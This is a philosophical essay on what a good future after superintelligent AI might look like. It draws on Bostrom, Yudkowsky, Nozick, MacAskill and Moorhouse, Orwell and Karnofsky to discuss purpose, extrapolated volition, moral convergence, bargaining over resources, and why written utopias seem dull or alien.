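Agatonović (2025) argues in *Humanology* that Bostrom's thought experiment overlooks how closely meaning and value are tied to work. People have traditionally realised themselves through work, and he fears that a world full of autonomous machines could leave humanity enslaved by its own ideas. Bostrom discusses life without jobs at length, and points out that nobody considers childhood or retirement a failure. But these examples tell us more about shallow redundancy than deep redundancy, because a retired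 man may still be the only person who can collect his granddaughter from school.

A stronger reply to Agatonović distinguishes making things from being needed. A potter in a solved world could still learn to make better bowls and see her own skill in them. If this is what people get from work, they could keep it. But any need to have others depend on what they make would mostly go unmet, except when a friend wants something made by them in particular.

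### The Culture and its superior minds

Yudkowsky thinks having something to do is not enough if far greater minds nearby are doing everything important. His example in *Amputation of Destiny* is the Culture, the interstellar society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its people are healthy and beautiful, have glands that release pleasant drugs on command, and usually choose to die after about four hundred years. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and large settlements. Banks writes that the Culture could satisfy every desire from within itself except one, "the urge not to feel useless". It deals with that desire by doing good works among less advanced civilisations.

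Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help to defeat the White Witch, but Aslan could have done it without them. In the Culture, too, humans are no longer the main characters. Yudkowsky asks whether you would choose to have the Minds around if you could have the same health, wealth and prospects of growth without them. If the wealth is impossible without the Minds, he argues, they are a drawback people accept to get it, rather than part of what makes the Culture good.

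He doesn't accept good works as a solution, because the Minds could do them better and faster, so giving people small parts is a pretence. He also argues that if the Culture's way of life needs outside justification, it isn't good enough and ought to change. He suggests either keeping superintelligences out of the places where humans live and compete, or creating human-level people whose emotions don't make them feel overshadowed. For the people already alive, he would rather make the first superintelligence without consciousness and let humans grow into greater minds at a pace that suits them.

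If the machine were not conscious, no greater person would have taken the leading part, but people would still not be made useful, because the machine could do their jobs better than they can. For people to be useful, the machine has to hold back. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Higher Purpose*, says it should fix a problem when fixing it at once matters more than leaving it to people's own efforts. It might cure every cancer and leave a leaking roof to the householder. Bostrom's puzzle assumes that help is always available on request, so the two writers are partly describing different worlds. Yudkowsky's world would contain real problems, though the householder would know that the machine could have fixed her roof in seconds. As with the boatbuilder's archive, holding back is easier to justify when little depends on the repair.

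One reader pointed out that among six billion people somebody will want to become a Mind immediately, and could then overshadow everyone else. Limiting how fast a person may grow would prevent this, but the reader found it odd to hold one person back because others weren't ready. Yudkowsky's first remedy suggests a milder rule that lets people grow as fast as they like if they then move away.

Another reader hoped that trade would keep humans useful. Even a Mind that is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to people, as a fast-typing lawyer gains by hiring a typist. But a reply in the same discussion points out that this might fail if the resources that support one human could run a second Mind instead. Suppose each Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can make one of either. Two Minds can then make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human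 can make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Anyone who wanted the most output would choose the second Mind, and would keep humans only for some other reason.

### When few people need rescuing

The Culture's good works raise the question of what altruists would do if they ran out of people to help. In *Higher Purpose*, Yudkowsky accepts that having a purpose makes people happier, but he dislikes the advice to pick a cause for that reason, because someone who does so is still thinking about herself. He thinks a real purpose begins when a person sees an old woman pass by, realises that about a hundred thousand people die of old age every day, and sets out to do something about it.

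An altruist would not want more victims just to keep herself busy, and once the rescuing was done she would still have friends, family, truth, art and freedom to care about. Yudkowsky thinks altruists would instead have to get used to having no solvable problems so urgent that it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine solves them. He adds that anyone who wants the memory of having saved a life should hurry, since a time may come when nobody in civilisation needs help as badly as dozens of people you now pass on the street.

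Readers suggested that altruists could go on to make happy people happier. In Bostrom's world, machines would presumably be better at that too. Another reader, Abigail, enjoys serving others and would be content to sing something simple acceptably well and give one person a moment's pleasure. This could still give her a purpose in a solved world if the listener is glad that Abigail is the one singing.

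Yudkowsky's distinction also helps sort Bostrom's examples. Alexander describes a version in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a real difference to her. He finds this a little gimmicky. By Yudkowsky's standard it is worse, because it creates a victim to give somebody a purpose. The grandmother who hoped her family would remember her, however, had her own reasons for wanting it, so they can think about her rather than about whether they are being useful.

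### Whose purposes these are

The economist Robin Hanson doubts the question deserves so much attention. In his review on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he cares more about what vastly more capable creatures would do in the future than about what someone like him would do. He also thinks it unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. A related objection in Arena Magazine is that people who could redesign themselves would want to change and would soon stop being recognisably human.

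Bostrom sets aside the problem of getting to a good future, though he says most effort should go into it. He asks what happens if we get there, and that question can be worth answering even if getting there is unlikely. The people who will influence what comes next are also still human, with human values to consult. Neither point shows that the answers will mean much to whoever is alive in ten thousand years.

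Hanson also criticises Bostrom's answers for suiting academics in rich Western countries. He finds little in the book about honour, the joy of hearing a defeated enemy lament, or having as many descendants as there are stars in the sky. Bostrom's framework can accommodate some of these. Honour depends on other people and on tradition, and he expects natural purposes to survive in both. As for the descendants, a commenter noted that only about 5,000 stars are visible at night. If everyone in a family had two children, and no two descendants had children together, the thirteenth generation alone would have more than 8,000 members.

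Conquest is more difficult, because one person's victory is another's defeat. A solved world could offer it as a game, with opponents who had agreed to play and could go home afterwards. That might satisfy someone who, like a golfer, is content with a game, but it would not satisfy a conqueror who wanted the laments of the defeated to be real.

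## Choosing a process instead of describing the result

One list of good things cannot satisfy both a conqueror who wants real victims and a woman who wants to play a flute somebody else made. Lists are also bound to leave something out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that human psychology contains 245 separate drives and that someone copies ten of them into a powerful machine. Even if the copies were perfect, the machine would ignore the other 235, so it might keep everyone safe without leaving anyone free.

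Indirect specification avoids this by settling how people will make decisions instead of making the decisions in advance. A woman writing a will can list which niece gets each piece of furniture, or she can appoint a trustee. A trustee can decide who should get a piano she buys after writing the will, but she has to choose the trustee well. Proposals of this kind differ mainly in who is trusted to decide.

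### Many communities and the right to leave

Robert Nozick, who invented the experience machine, trusted people to decide which world suits them by moving between worlds. In his thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), you can imagine any world you like and live there. Everyone you imagine can do the same, and can leave your world for a better one. If a king imagines a world with a million servants, the servants will soon leave. A world lasts only if its members can't imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in.

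Nozick thought the nearest real equivalent is a large number of communities under a minimal state. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a blog post, explains that the state would stop communities from attacking one another and protect each person's right to leave. The communities themselves could be highly illiberal. Nozick's reason for not designing one good society resembles Yudkowsky's objection to lists. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) reports that Nozick thought people and their relationships were so complex that nobody was likely to be able to plan the ideal society, even if there was one. His framework would suit Alicorn, because she could live in a town with a good flute shop and the whittlers could have a valley to themselves.

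People lose nothing by leaving in the thought experiment, but they do in real life. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) adds that communities affect their neighbours, that it takes effort to find out what life is like elsewhere, and that a community may lie to its members. A woman who had spent thirty years in a commune that owns everything jointly could go whenever she liked, but she would have no savings and her friends would stay behind. If the commune treated her a little worse each year, she would stay until the treatment became worse than leaving. The right to leave therefore protects her from great cruelty much better than from moderate unhappiness.

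Children are in a weaker position because they don't choose where they grow up. Natural Rights Libertarian points out that parents in an isolated community might teach them so little that they knew of no other way of life and couldn't manage anywhere else. The state could require every child to learn about the alternatives, but this might destroy communities that exist to keep those alternatives out.

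Such a rule would also favour one idea of a good life, and critics say that the rules of the minimal state already do. Nozick replies that unequal results don't make a rule unfair if it has an independent justification. Even if he is right, his framework then depends on a moral theory that many people reject. In a later book, quoted in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he says that a society should compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, which are rights against interference. People who think the rich owe support to the poor could object that the rich could all move to a town with no taxes. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's objection that people could achieve Nozick's utopia outside the state but not within it. The minimal state certainly has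 no place for people whose ideal is to live without a state.

### Rules that nobody adjusts

Yudkowsky worries about a different threat to freedom, a helper much more powerful than the people it helps. His post *Free to Optimize* begins with courts, which follow old decisions even when a judge could think of a better one, because people need to know how the law will apply before they sign contracts and make plans. The law doesn't have to make the world perfect to give people a predictable setting in which to improve their own futures.

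A powerful helper can take away your control over your life even if it does very little. Suppose an AI foresees that you will earn $999,750 and wants you to have at least a million, so it gives you $250. Your effort didn't affect the total, because if you were going to earn nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole million. If it instead gives you a million regardless of what you earn and then leaves you alone, you end up with $1,999,750, and every dollar you earn adds to the total. The second gift is 4,000 times as large, but it leaves you more control over your life.

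Yudkowsky proposes improving the rules of the world and then leaving them alone. People know that gravity applies without exception, so they don't pray to it to spare an aeroplane, and once they understand it they can build aeroplanes that fly. He would like a nicer world to work the same way, with rules that ordinary people can learn and use.

One reader doubted that such rules could be simple. Yudkowsky, for example, wishes that no one should ever lose the use of her legs through a moment's inattention. Whatever applied that rule would have to understand people well enough to tell inattention from a deliberate risk, and an accident from an operation, which a physical law like gravity can't do. It would look a good deal like the meddling power it was supposed to replace. Someone replied in the discussion that people can predict judges, however complicated judging is, because people and judges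 think in similar ways, but conceded that a mind cleverer than any human would be harder to predict.

Yudkowsky says modern legal systems fail his test because nobody can know all the regulations. A comment under the post suggests that the whole law should be short enough for one person to read in a month. This limit is generous, since someone reading 250 words a minute for fifteen hours a day would get through nearly seven million words in a month.

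Somebody also has to choose the rules. If water could not drown anyone, parents would worry less, but the boatbuilder's morning sail would lose most of its danger. Whoever wrote that rule would be choosing safety over adventure for everyone, and the more stable the rules are, the harder it is to correct a bad choice. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky suggested a world with a few simple background rules only as a guess. He thought humanity's considered wishes should decide whether to have them.

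### What people would want if they knew more

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B, so giving him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everyone. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, and would then act where those wishes agreed.

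Under this process, a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a mild and confused one among 60%. Yudkowsky also considered how far each wish was from a person's present thinking. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes at once, but other conclusions might take years to explain to him, and some might always baffle him. Yudkowsky wanted these distant wishes to serve mainly as warnings. If humanity's remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now follow, the AI shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with it, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. Later in the essay he became less sure about starting with rules like this, because they might make it too hard to replace a poor procedure with a better one.

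He argues that the proposal is fair by imagining terrorists who are building such a machine and are careful enough to fear that they are wrong about something. It would be useless for you to tell them to adopt your values, or for them to tell you to adopt theirs. Both sides could accept the advice to find out what everyone would want after learning more. But each would accept it partly because it expected the answer to match its own values, and at least one would be disappointed.

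The losers might then ask why they should obey wishes they don't have. Elina Makropulos could see nothing to look forward to in life as a contented beekeeper, and Fred may feel the same about satisfying the preferences he would have after thinking for a million years. The objection is weak if more thought only teaches him which box to open, but it gets stronger the more his values change.

The answer could also depend on which definition of volition the procedure starts from. Yudkowsky allows that several reasonable definitions might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere nice to live, which is enough for someone who wants a life worth continuing but not for someone who wants the best possible future.

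The procedure also has to settle whose wishes count. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, and an AI that followed only the baby's own wishes might turn it into something else. Yudkowsky would leave this to the extrapolated wishes of humanity as a whole. Other people would then decide for babies, much as they would in Nozick's communities.

The result would be hard to check. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he expects even a good future to horrify people at first, as the present would horrify Franklin. A judge who vetoed whatever horrified her would block real progress, while one who had learned to ignore her horror might let a disaster through. Building the system may be even harder. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's opinion that doing it with ordinary programming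 would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless".

### Waiting before anything irreversible

If no machine can predict what people would conclude after long thought, people could do the thinking themselves. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats this as one kind of viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future. Society could aim for such a state without knowing what the best future is, just as a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do can still see that a good education will help.

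MacAskill wrote in 2025 that people should act as if they had almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He therefore rejects the utopian approach of picking an ideal society and aiming for it. He has more sympathy for reformers who deal with one urgent problem at a time, but he expects superintelligent machines to bring many huge problems at once. Piecemeal reform also gives people no way to decide whether to hurry towards new cures or slow down and become wiser first. His provisional list for a viatopia includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and debates in which better arguments win over time. These would be useful to a society whatever its goals, much as good health is to a person.

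Two items on the list are in tension. MacAskill wants many futures to remain possible and wants the institutions that keep them possible to be hard to overturn. But institutions strong enough to stop anyone from settling another galaxy too early would also be strong enough to rule. Their leaders could control which arguments people heard, or announce that the debate was over. Some ideas might even become dominant without leaders' help, because people who considered them would find it almost impossible to give them up.

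The risk of someone capturing the process adds up over time. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 each year, the process has about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years without being captured, but only a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand. A shorter reflection would be safer from capture but leave less time to find mistakes. It is also unclear when a reflection should end, since a group that likes things as they are can always ask for more time. A deadline would prevent that, but it could force a decision before anyone was ready.

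### Whether people would come to agree

Both extrapolated wishes and a long reflection work best if people who think for long enough reach similar conclusions. In *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay published by the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would. They accept that people already agree on the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims can all want them. Once everyone has plenty, a hedonist might choose a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants would see little value in that life.

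Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever directions they take. But if their directions differ by even ten degrees, they are about seventeen miles apart after a hundred miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement may only mean that they haven't reflected enough for their views to diverge.

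Past moral progress is not much better evidence. Modern people naturally think history has moved in the right direction, because they hold the values it moved towards. Some changes also began under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the US government pushed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People who suffered discrimination could also protest and organise, which chickens on factory farms can't do.

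People might discover moral facts, if there are any, and find them too strange to act on. If there are none, it is hard to see why people with different starting points would reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became hedonists would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was best. Others might not care what their wiser selves thought. A woman buying her husband a birthday present may suspect that, after endless reflection, she would no longer put him before strangers, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

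Great wealth might make people more generous, since most people want only so much for themselves, but billionaires are not an encouraging example. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income.

This disagreement matters most to people who want a near-best future. If one bad factor can ruin a future, as in the product model, people who agree on almost everything could still see each other's ideal futures as a waste.

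### When a bargain can replace agreement

People who never agree about what makes a future good can still trade, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the most likely route to a mostly great future, if such futures are as hard to reach as they think. In their example, most people want the common-sense utopia, and a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, and both get nearly everything they want.

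To see why this bargain works, suppose there are 20 billion galaxies and each group starts with half of every one. The majority (call them settlers) care only about the Milky Way, and the hedonists value all galaxies equally, so each group begins with 50% of what it wants. The hedonists then trade their half of the Milky Way for the settlers' half of every other galaxy. The settlers now have everything they want, and the hedonists have all but one part in 20 billion. The trade would still work if the hedonists started with only 1% of each galaxy, because the settlers would rather have the last 1% of the Milky Way than all the galaxies they don't care about.

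The bargain fails if both groups value every galaxy equally and neither sees any value in the other's use of it, because whatever one group gains, the other loses. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship.

The bargain can still work if some use of the galaxies serves both groups. People who want bliss and people who want wisdom could agree to create a society that is both blissful and wise. Suppose each group thinks a galaxy used this way is 90% as good as its own ideal. If the groups have equal shares, they can use every galaxy this way and get 90% each. A group that starts with 99% would lose by agreeing to that. But if they share only a tenth of the galaxies and the larger group uses the rest as it likes, it still gets 99%, and the smaller group rises from 1% to 9%.

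| What the two groups want | Starting from 50% and 50% | Starting from 99% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Different galaxies | nearly 100% each | nearly 100% each |
| The same galaxies, with a shared use worth 90% to each | 90% each | 99% and 9% |
| The same galaxies, with no shared use | 50% each | 99% and 1% |

In the bottom row, each group ends with what it had at the start, so the outcome depends on how much power people with good values have to begin with. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1 person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, such people might be about 1 in 100 of those whose wants grow in proportion to resources. In *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, a reader finds the series' main argument robust but complains of too much speculation about how the future will go, which seems fair here.

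A long reflection could make trade harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people who now want a pleasant life in one place might decide, after more thought or with much more wealth, that they want as many galaxies as possible. The groups would then move down the table. Bargaining before the reflection would be easier, but it might commit people to a deal they later regret.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's arguments still made MacAskill more hopeful. He once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be, and he now says 5% to 10%. He and Moorhouse warn that if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the right values. Majority rule is also risky, because a majority could ban things that only a minority values.

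Threats could ruin even a bargain that would otherwise work. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. If he thinks a galaxy of misery is 100 times as bad as a happy one is good, and she carries out such threats in 1% of the galaxies, the harm outweighs everything he has gained in the other 99%. His total is 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than extinction. A state that enforced only the rights of people would have no reason to stop her if she owned the animals.

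## Why written utopias repel their readers

A good process might lead to an excellent future without showing anyone what it would look like. Writers have tried for centuries to describe one, with poor results. George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), complained that the favourable utopias were "invariably unappetising". His essay appeared on Christmas Eve in *Tribune*, the left-wing weekly where he was literary editor. Editors now usually print it as "Can Socialists Be Happy?", though Yudkowsky quotes it under the title "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun".

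### Happiness as relief

Orwell starts with a convincing description of happiness. In Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, the poor Cratchit family sit down to a good dinner and seem to enjoy themselves. Orwell thinks readers believe in the family's happiness because it is incomplete. The Cratchits rarely have enough to eat, and Christmas comes only once a year.

George Orwell finds descriptions of permanent happiness unconvincing. In novels such as *Men Like Gods*, H. G. Wells imagines worlds without war, poverty, disease and overwork. Everyone wants to be rid of these, but Orwell doubts that anyone wants to live in Wells's utopia, which he describes as a garden suburb "infested by naked schoolmarms". The kind and reasonable people of William Morris's *News from Nowhere* leave him with a feeling of watery melancholy.

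Jonathan Swift is a better test, because nobody can blame his failure on a lack of talent. Orwell thinks the early parts of *Gulliver's Travels* may be the most devastating attack on human society ever written. But the Houyhnhnms, the wise horses Swift admires, are dreary. They never quarrel, avoid passion, and seem rather glad to die. Christian writers have done no better with heaven. Preachers could terrify a congregation with hell, but for heaven they fell back on gold, hymns and words like "bliss", and hardly tried to say what it consisted of.

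Orwell thought written utopias repel readers because people picture happiness as relief from something. When most people were poor and overworked, they imagined heaven as endless rest in a place paved with gold. Medieval songs about spring were joyful because spring meant milk and fresh meat after months of salt pork in a smoky hut. Relief fades once the hardship is far enough in the past, so writers who try to make it permanent fail. Orwell compares them to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

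Orwell's argument fits his examples well, but contrast doesn't require misery. Appetites come back by themselves, as they do for Fischer's repeatable pleasures, and even a rich family can save one special dinner for Christmas. The Cratchits could enjoy their meal without worrying about going hungry in January, as long as they had an appetite. The argument is therefore strongest against worlds where pleasure never stops, such as the endless feasting and hunting that Voltaire gives a French king and his mistress, and weaker against worlds that have only eliminated hardship.

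His evidence is also limited to what a few famous authors managed to write. He says that people cannot describe happiness without contrast, but says only that they "perhaps" cannot imagine it either. Someone may be able to imagine a life she would love and still be unable to make it attractive on paper.

Orwell had other reasons for distrusting utopias, which the literary scholar John Farrell traces in *George Orwell's Dystopian Socialism* (2023). In *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937), Orwell worried that machines would make the world so safe that people would have no outlet for effort and would create artificial dangers to exercise their courage. Bostrom's zones without rescue are much the same idea, though Orwell meant it as a criticism. Orwell also thought the dislike of comfort had political consequences. In a review of *Mein Kampf*, he observed that socialists had offered people a good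 time, while Hitler had won over a whole nation by offering struggle, danger and death.

Farrell takes all this to imply that the pursuit of happiness is a mistake. Orwell's essay concludes more mildly that socialists should aim at human brotherhood, let happiness come as a by-product if it comes at all, and predict the future only in broad terms. In a column in the same issue of *Tribune*, he wrote that socialists claim they can make the world better, not perfect. So he was happy to name clear improvements on the present and objected only to attempts to describe the finished world.

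### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, took up the question in 2021. He had looked for social scientists who study what a very good society might be like, and found mainly literary critics. He also went to the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where much of the discussion was about dystopias and several people told him they had come because the conference was nearby.

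In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky examines his own reactions to an encyclopedia's summary of *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Members work about four hours a day, can choose a new workplace every morning, and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky thinks nearly every sentence in the summary describes an improvement for most people. But when he puts them together, he pictures fake smiles, a vague pressure not to complain, and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for. When he reads that the community raises its children together and has a taboo against thanking anyone personally, he begins to imagine that everyone is either brainwashed or forced to conform while pretending to be free.

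Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to have three faults. The first is Orwell's complaint that they are dull. Karnofsky attributes this to a lack of conflict, and he thinks conflict matters in life as well as in books. People become close by getting through difficulties together, and many jokes are at somebody's expense.

Utopias also sound homogeneous. An author has to describe particular activities, but any particular way of life appeals to only a few people. If the author shows everyone enjoying chess after four hours of work, a reader who hates chess wonders what happens to people like her. Karnofsky thinks this is why so many utopias seem totalitarian even when the author never mentions force.

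Finally, utopias sound alien. People value many things about their lives that they cannot easily list, so an invented world always seems to be missing something. They also tend to prefer what they are used to. Karnofsky suspects that an accurate description of the present would have sounded like a nightmare to most people a thousand years ago.

He finds all three faults in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which Huxley intended as a dystopia. Its people have peace, wealth and advanced technology. The state designs and raises all the children. One young man remembers with horror that he once had to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted. An outsider called the Savage says he would rather have poetry, freedom and real danger. One of the world's rulers replies that the Savage is also asking for hunger, cancer and typhoid, and the Savage says he claims them all.

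Karnofsky thinks almost any utopia becomes a dystopia if an author describes it in enough detail, and that Huxley only had to exaggerate this effect. But a reader who objects to a state that leaves nobody any choice in love has found a fault in the society, not just in Huxley's description of it. The Savage's choice is also a false one, since a world could have poetry and danger without typhoid. *Walden Two* is better evidence for Karnofsky's view, because he dislikes the whole even though he approves of most of the parts.

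Some people also distrust utopias because they think anyone who believes in a perfect future will be willing to commit any crime to reach it, and they point to the history of communism. Karnofsky isn't convinced, because people also hold strong views about present-day policy without attracting the same scorn. But someone who expects paradise to last forever can use it to excuse far more cruelty than someone who wants a better tax system. This distrust still doesn't explain why Swift's horses are boring, since readers can find them boring without suspecting them of anything.

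An author can avoid making a utopia seem dull, homogeneous and alien by leaving out the details and emphasising choice, as Nozick does with his many communities. A world like Nozick's did better than any other in Karnofsky's poll. But it is hard to feel much about a world you can't picture, and if the author adds enough detail to make it vivid, readers start to find the same three faults in it again.

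### Changing the present by degrees

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky tries to escape this dilemma by describing a range of worlds, from one almost identical to the present to one that keeps nothing of it. The first is today's world without cancer. It isn't very exciting, but hardly anyone would find it sinister. You can then remove other diseases, hunger, racism and anything else that seems plainly bad. At the far end, everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time, perhaps by living through one lovely moment over and over without remembering the last time.

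He puts two worlds in between. In the more conservative one, everybody has enough to live on and nobody can physically force anyone else to do anything. People spend their time on art, games and science far more ambitious than today's. One work of art, which people call a "song", takes its audience through fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart. It ends with the person wandering into a bar where a band is playing a song that perfectly suits the moment. People still have careers and fail at them, envy one another and make fun of other people's taste.

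The more radical world is the same except that nearly everyone has become much calmer, through meditation or something like it. They mind failure less and are rarely jealous. Karnofsky finds this version a little duller and stranger than the other. That is only one man's reaction, but the comparison is good because it changes only one feature. Orwell's examples differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature put him off.

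Karnofsky's last suggestion is a waiting room with four doors, one for each of these worlds. Everyone chooses a door and decides how to reconsider the choice later. You might keep a secret password that brings you back at any time, or you might forget that the waiting room exists and return to it after ten years, free to resume the same life or try another door. People live long enough for at least two attempts of 60 or 70 years behind each door, or about 500 years in all, and anyone can design a new world and add a door for it. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, though he wouldn't say that of any of the four worlds alone.

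The doors deal well with homogeneity. The option to forget also helps with unwanted exits, because a climber who doesn't know about the waiting room can't be distracted by the thought of going back to it. But if her life behind the door becomes miserable in the second year, she has to endure eight more. The doors also don't resolve conflicts between people's wishes. If a woman wants the calmer world and her husband wants the more competitive one, they can't both get their way and stay together.

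Karnofsky hopes that every reader will find some point along the range that she would be happy with, but a range doesn't guarantee this. If a reader thinks a world is good enough only after 50 changes to the present, but too strange after 30, no number of changes will satisfy her. If she could tolerate 70, anything from 50 to 70 would do. Karnofsky expects most readers to find each of his worlds either too timid or too radical.

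His better argument is that people would get there one step at a time. Many features of modern life would horrify a visitor from 300 years ago, but someone who had lived through the whole period might feel all right about them. The reader who can tolerate only 30 changes now might live with 25 of them for a while and then be ready for 30 more, which would take her past the 50 she needs.

People could also make different choices along the way. Karnofsky points out that many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, but those who want monogamy can still choose it. A change that sounds awful when you imagine everyone adopting it may be harmless, or even good, if only some people do.

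But people can get used to bad changes too, so a world may feel normal to those who reached it gradually without being good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that whole societies have lived with slavery without most people seeing it as wrong.

### Utopias that shock their authors

Yudkowsky thinks a good future should seem strange. Utopian writers usually make theirs comforting and safe, because they want to show how well things would go if everyone became, say, a Marxist or a follower of Ayn Rand. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he observes that films from the 1940s and 1950s seem more alien to him than recent films set hundreds of years in the future. A man may slap a woman in a film from 1950, whereas the people in a recent film's future usually have the filmmakers' own manners.

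He tried to avoid this in his own fiction by inventing a better world where he would be out of place. He added any idea that offended him but was arguably good. For example, he loved the idea of science as public knowledge, so his world had no textbooks. Talking about science in public there was as rude as giving away the end of a film, because it deprived other people of the chance to discover it themselves.

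The result seemed better to him than any future he had seriously proposed. Those had been sober and safe, with everything voluntary and all the exits clearly marked. He began to suspect that he had designed them to reassure people in constant danger of death or injury, rather than to suit the daily lives of less frightened people. This is close to Orwell's point about toothache, since a frightened author may imagine a world that offers little besides safety.

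Yudkowsky continues the idea in his next post, "Building Weirdtopia", where he complains that most utopias only confirm their authors' opinions. Looking for offensive ideas, as he proposes, is a useful correction because it leads a writer to consider some she would otherwise have ignored. But as he admits, a shocking idea isn't necessarily a good one.

The example of the textbooks is open to dispute. One reader suggested keeping them but using them like video game guides, which players consult only when they get stuck. Yudkowsky asked what the reader would do with a guide to the rest of his own life. The reader said he would use it to get out of his current money troubles, then lock it in a bank and try to leave it there, though he might search it for a cure for cancer first. Yudkowsky's own example of the alien with a cancer cure supports that exception, which would apply to much of medicine.

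Yudkowsky's experiment is hard to draw firm conclusions from. At the time he had published only glimpses of the story's setting, so other people couldn't judge it, and he couldn't think of a second world that shocked him as much. The first one also stopped shocking him. He found it so seductive that he had to make a serious effort not to be drawn in, and he suspected this happens when a world suits one person too well. An author who sets out to offend himself may therefore end up with another utopia he likes.

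### Whether the trouble is in the future or in the story

Written utopias might fail because people need trouble in their lives, which would make good futures really unattractive. Or they might fail only because stories need trouble. Yudkowsky argues in "Serious Stories", another post in the sequence, that stories depend on pain and conflict, and guides for novelists give similar advice. Most people would like to have a perfect week at the seaside, even though it would make a bad novel.

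The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Case | If good futures are unattractive | If only stories need trouble |
|---|---|---|
| A description with no plot | Readers still dislike the world | Readers like it much better |
| A story with all the trouble outside the good society | Readers may enjoy it but wouldn't want to live in the society | Readers enjoy it and would like to live there |
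| Someone's own life becomes safer and easier | She gets restless and wants the trouble back | She is glad, though she has less to tell |

Karnofsky was repelled by the community in *Walden Two* even as described in an encyclopedia entry, which has no plot to spoil, so the needs of stories can't be the whole explanation. People in his survey strongly approved of single features, such as an end to hunger, that also have no plot. Readers seem to like the separate improvements but dislike the complete world, which neither explanation predicts. His point about homogeneity fits better, because people can approve of ending hunger without imagining a whole way of life.

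Karnofsky considers *Star Trek* and Banks's Culture novels the most successful utopias of recent times. Both set most of their action where an advanced civilisation meets hostile ones. Their success shows that a good society can appear in a good story, but not that readers would want to live there, since many people enjoy war films and would hate to be in a war.

The Cratchits illustrate the third case. If the family became rich enough to have a goose every Sunday, Dickens would lose his scene, because they would soon stop saying much about the goose. But they would hardly want to be hungry again. Orwell's example therefore works better as advice to novelists than as a reason to doubt that plenty is good for people.

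People who have plenty to eat still seek out effort, such as running marathons and climbing mountains, so Orwell was probably right that a life in which nothing was difficult would frustrate them. Jokes often need something to go wrong, but a minor mishap is enough, such as a cake falling on the floor. Orwell therefore overstated the case when he claimed, in a review that Farrell quotes, that humour and the sense of fun ultimately depend on the existence of evil.

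So each explanation is partly right. People probably need some difficulty, so a world without any would be unattractive for good reason. But stories usually need more trouble, and more serious trouble, than lives do. A life with hard problems, arguments and the occasional failure could be very good to live and still give a novelist too little material. Both explanations predict that writers will find hell easier to describe than heaven, so evidence that they do doesn't favor either one.

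### Other ways to write about a good future

In Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", first published in 2008, someone from a very good future writes to people in the present. Bostrom avoids inventing a society for the letter to describe. Instead, the letter's writer asks the reader to recall the best moments of her life and notice how quickly her memory of them has faded. The writer presents those moments as evidence that life can be much better than it usually is, then asks her to imagine going much further in the same direction.

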